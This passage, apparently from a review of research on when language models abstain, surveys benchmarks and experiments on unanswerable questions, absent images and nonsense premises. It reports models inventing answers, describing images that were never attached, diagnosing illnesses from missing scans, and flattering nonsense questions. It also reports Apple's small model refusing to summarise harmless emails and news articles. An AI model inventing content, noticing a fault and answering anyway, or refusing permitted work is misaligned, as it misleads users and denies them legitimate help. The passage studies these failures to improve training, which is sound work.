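This comparison is relevant to model-written data because DeepSeek R1 Distill is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger model R1. If R1's answers nearly always reached a solution, the theory would predict a drop in abstention like this one, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not examine the training data.

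The test procedure may explain part of the drop. To get a reply from s1.1, the researchers added "Final Answer:" after its reasoning, which encourages a definite answer. They gave the ordinary models no such cue. There was a similar drop in the SUM experiment after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, though, without this difference in procedure. Reasoning models also don't always do much worse. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

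The judge was a small Llama model that agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its prompt stated whether the tested model should have abstained, which could have biased its verdicts. Gaps of two or three points between models therefore mean little, but judge error is unlikely to explain drops of 20 and 28 points.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the open model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which it abstained:

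| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 44% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| Preference training | 53% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |

Questions whose background lacks a key detail were an exception to the averages. Abstention on them got worse over training, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such prompts. Training examples that gave invented answers to such prompts could also have caused the drop.

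Training on similar questions may explain some of the gains on other kinds of question. Tülu's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, a collection that also supplied several of AbstentionBench's test sets. This would be consistent with the image experiments, where students needed training examples of each kind of fault.

### Images that nobody attached

Newer models still failed on one of the simplest missing-input tasks. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, license plates and circuit diagrams. They sent these without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time.

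When asked about images that had not been provided, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it reported diseases more often than it found nothing wrong or declined. Heart attacks and skin cancer were among the common diagnoses.

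The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. A common evaluation instruction, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat interfaces than when accessed through code, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed that advantage. An app could easily produce a similar message after a failed upload.

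The scoring was crude. GPT-5, the judge, counted a reply as an invention unless the reply mentioned a missing image or showed any sign of uncertainty. A hesitant description of an imaginary X-ray would therefore pass, and a reply that sensibly treated the question as a general one would fail. The researchers tried to prevent the second error by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions.

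Models can also score well on ordinary tests by answering as if they could see a missing image. Four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six image and video benchmarks when the images and videos were missing. In a further comparison on three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A developer who chooses training methods by benchmark accuracy could therefore end up favoring models that answer as if the image were there.

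Asadi and colleagues also trained a model entirely on missing-input tasks, though for a different purpose. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter, text-only Qwen model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it beat the leading image models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average by exploiting patterns in the wording. It also wrote convincing explanations of what the X-rays showed. The experiment did not measure abstention, but it shows that a model trained on such data can learn to answer the questions and to write as if it had seen the missing images.

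Their explanation is that training with images rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it, so the model learns to rely on text when that is easier. They acknowledge that testing this requires controlled training experiments. The blank-image study described earlier is one such experiment, and its result fits their explanation, since training only on questions with the right image made inventions more common.

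### Questions that make no sense

A false premise is harder to spot when it sounds professional. BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, has 100 nonsensical questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. One is about a board resolution's "fiduciary intensity", a made-up legal measure.

Gostev's GitHub page for the benchmark, *BullshitBench v2* (under the name petergpt), defines three grades for replies. A reply is "clear pushback" if the model rejects the premise, "partial challenge" if it raises problems but still engages with the premise, and "accepted nonsense" if it treats the question as valid. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade every reply.

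Arena, a website that compares AI models, published results for 88 configurations, counting the same model separately at different reasoning settings. Clear pushback ranged from 2% of questions for GPT-4o mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best model from another company was Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, at 78%. Changes over time differed just as much:

| Developer | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
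| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

OpenAI's score quadrupled, so Arena's claim that OpenAI and Google "have not improved much" seems harsh. But progress is uneven. The chat version of GPT-5.5, which petergpt added in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

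### Detection or manner of reply?

The main objection to BullshitBench is that it measures how a model replies rather than whether it detects the nonsense. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique that shares the benchmark's name, analyzes 8,000 replies. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that fiduciary intensity "is not a standard legal term", then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this reply the lowest grade, the same as for a reply that shows no sign of detecting the nonsense.

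A search for explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in 194 of the 3,242 replies with the lowest grade, or 6%. The share that pushed back is probably higher, because the same search found such phrases in only about a third of the replies graded as clear pushback. Moving the 194 replies up to the middle grade would hardly change the ranking. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, DeepSeek's average would rise from 0.43 to 0.48 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36.

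Ashita Orbis also concedes that the benchmark's choice is defensible. A user who receives a complete scoring system for fiduciary intensity may well use it, whatever the response's first sentence said. The distinction still matters for a study of training data, because a model that notices a fault and answers anyway needs different training examples from one that never notices it.

The same disagreement affects the results on reasoning. Arena found that extra reasoning often lowered a model's score, and suggested that reasoning training makes models try to solve whatever they are given. Ashita Orbis blames the grading. With reasoning switched on or turned up, Claude models wrote slightly shorter replies and scored slightly higher. Other models wrote longer replies on average and scored slightly lower, perhaps because a warning is easier to overlook in a long reply.

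One of the critique's own examples weakens its argument. Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question about "elasticity" outright when run without reasoning, but with reasoning it began "This is a magnificent question" and offered an answer. According to the critique, the longer reply shows deeper understanding, but a user would end up believing the nonsense, so the low grade seems fair.

The judging is a weaker part of the test. Arena reports that the judges agree about 80% of the time, while Ashita Orbis found that 30% of replies did not get the same grade from all three. Google's judge rarely used the middle grade, and OpenAI's was noticeably more lenient with OpenAI's models. The Claude judge was slightly stricter with Claude models than the other two were, so favoritism by that judge does not explain Claude's lead.

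### Apple's on-device model

Companies also put small models on consumer devices, where an app may display the output without further checks. In August 2026, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*) tested the roughly three-billion-parameter model that Apple makes available to app developers. They gave it 110 false-premise questions and asked it to state its confidence. The model answered 76 (69.1%) with a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and abstained on or challenged the other 34.

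Three other small models did much better on the same questions. Gemma 3 4B confidently invented answers to 26.4% of them, Llama 3.2 3B to 12.7% and Ministral 3B to 7.3%. Some of this gap may come from how the models report confidence, because an invented answer with a confidence of 70 did not count. Apple's model nearly always reported about 99% confidence, even when it was wrong. It also had to reply in a fixed format, while the others ran on a different system, and Pandey and colleagues warn against reading too much into the ranking.

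Apple's model refused only one of 150 answerable questions, but it refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news articles. The other models refused none of these. Whether Apple's model refuses a task therefore has little to do with whether the task can be done.

Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features of single replies, including length, hedging and stated confidence, but it separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones barely better than chance. Asking the same question several times worked much better, because the model's uncertainty appeared only as variation between replies that each sounded certain. When the researchers made the system abstain if the answers disagreed, confidently invented answers fell from 75% to 3% in their test, though each question then took several times as much computing.

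### Do models miss the fault or answer anyway?

A model may invent an answer because it has no internal signal that the task is faulty. In that case, training data would have to teach it to recognize faults, using many kinds of fault and a sound version of each task for comparison. The model may instead have such a signal and answer anyway. The data would then mainly have to change the reply, and every invented answer in it would train the model to ignore the signal.

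As described earlier, Du and Hu found a direction in the activations that separates impossible tasks from answerable ones. This is the best evidence that models register at least some faults, but the direction could be a by-product that has no effect on the answer, so they also tried changing it.

The researchers added the direction to a model's activations while it was writing, to see if it would treat sound tasks as invalid. They also subtracted it, to see if the model would answer tasks it had previously recognized as impossible. Both changes worked in Mistral 7B. At the strongest setting, adding the direction made the model reject as invalid 35% of the sound code tasks it had answered normally, while a random direction of the same strength had almost no effect. In the experiments with the clearest results, the share of replies that changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher with this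 direction than with a random one.

The signal can therefore influence the answer, but normally it does so only in part. Du and Hu compared it with a direction based on the models' actual replies, which separates the impossible tasks they flagged from those they answered anyway. They measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Directions compared | Average cosine similarity |
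|---|---|
| Recognizing an impossible task and refusing a harmful request | 0.09 |
| Recognizing an impossible task and flagging it in the reply | 0.40 |
| Flagging an impossible task and refusing a harmful request | 0.08 |

This could help explain why a model like Apple's refuses harmless emails but accepts false premises. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not affect the signal for impossible ones. However, Apple's refusals could also come from a separate filter, and Du and Hu did not test its model.

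The separation from safety refusal seems to come from pretraining. In six pairs of models before and after instruction training, the cosine similarity rose by only 0.04 on average, so bad instruction data did not create the separation, and the instruction data these models received did little to reduce it. Du and Hu did not make the same comparison for the link between recognizing a fault and flagging it, the link that invented answers would be expected to weaken.

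There are reasons to be cautious about extending this result. Language models helped to label the replies, and the first author reviewed the uncertain cases but not every reply. The main tasks break formal rules of mathematics or programming. Du and Hu also tried questions about passages that did not contain the answer, which are closer to requests about a missing article. For those questions, they tested whether a model could be made to answer what it had recognized as unanswerable on only four cases or fewer per model.

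Reasoning models show the same behavior more directly. When Kirichenko and colleagues had their judge read the reasoning as well as the final reply, it found more expressions of doubt than in the reply alone, often followed by a definite answer. But the reasoning also contained doubts about answerable questions, especially for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to repeatedly interrupt its reasoning with "Wait", so doubt in the reasoning doesn't prove that a model has found the fault in a question.

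*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) proposes that a model asked about a missing image sometimes guesses from the text alone and sometimes forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. In two open models, the researchers could partly predict from the activations whether an answer given with the image would have been much the same without it. Predictions were most accurate for short questions about X-rays and scans, where the text gives few clues.

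Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that removing textual shortcuts from training data would help only with guesses from text. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis, and their labels are indirect, since a model that looks at an image can still give the same answer without it. Their conclusion also doesn't cover adding examples to the data. In the experiments described earlier, adding blank images with abstentions almost eliminated invented answers about blank images, whichever mechanism had produced them.

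### Why the scores cannot identify the cause

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave clear pushback more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.1. Better answers to unanswerable training tasks could have caused this, as could a different reward in reinforcement learning, a change in pretraining, or all of these together. Arena concludes that developers can train this skill, and Ashita Orbis points to Anthropic's published emphasis on honesty. Both ideas are plausible, but neither author had access to the training data. The controlled experiments in earlier sections are much better evidence that training can change this behavior.

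Comparisons between companies' models have the same problem, but with more differences at once: pretraining text, how developers filtered or repaired the instruction data, and the software that runs the models. Even Tülu 3, whose data is public, has no parallel version that went through the same training stages with only the answers to unanswerable tasks changed.

Anthropic has said that the developers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek trained on large numbers of conversations with Claude. In the critique of BullshitBench, these developers' models averaged 0.65 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, about 0.01 below models with no known connection to Claude, while Claude models averaged 1.35. Training on conversations with a model that abstains evidently doesn't guarantee that the new model will abstain too. One possible reason is that the conversations contained few unanswerable requests, but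 their contents are not public.

Scores for later models are also uncertain because anyone can download BullshitBench's questions and graded replies, and developers may have trained those models on them, deliberately or not. Kirichenko and colleagues give a similar warning about AbstentionBench.

The scores vary widely, which suggests that pretraining doesn't inevitably lead models to invent answers and that making models larger won't by itself solve the problem. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, clearly rejected 13% of the nonsense questions, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, rejected 78%.
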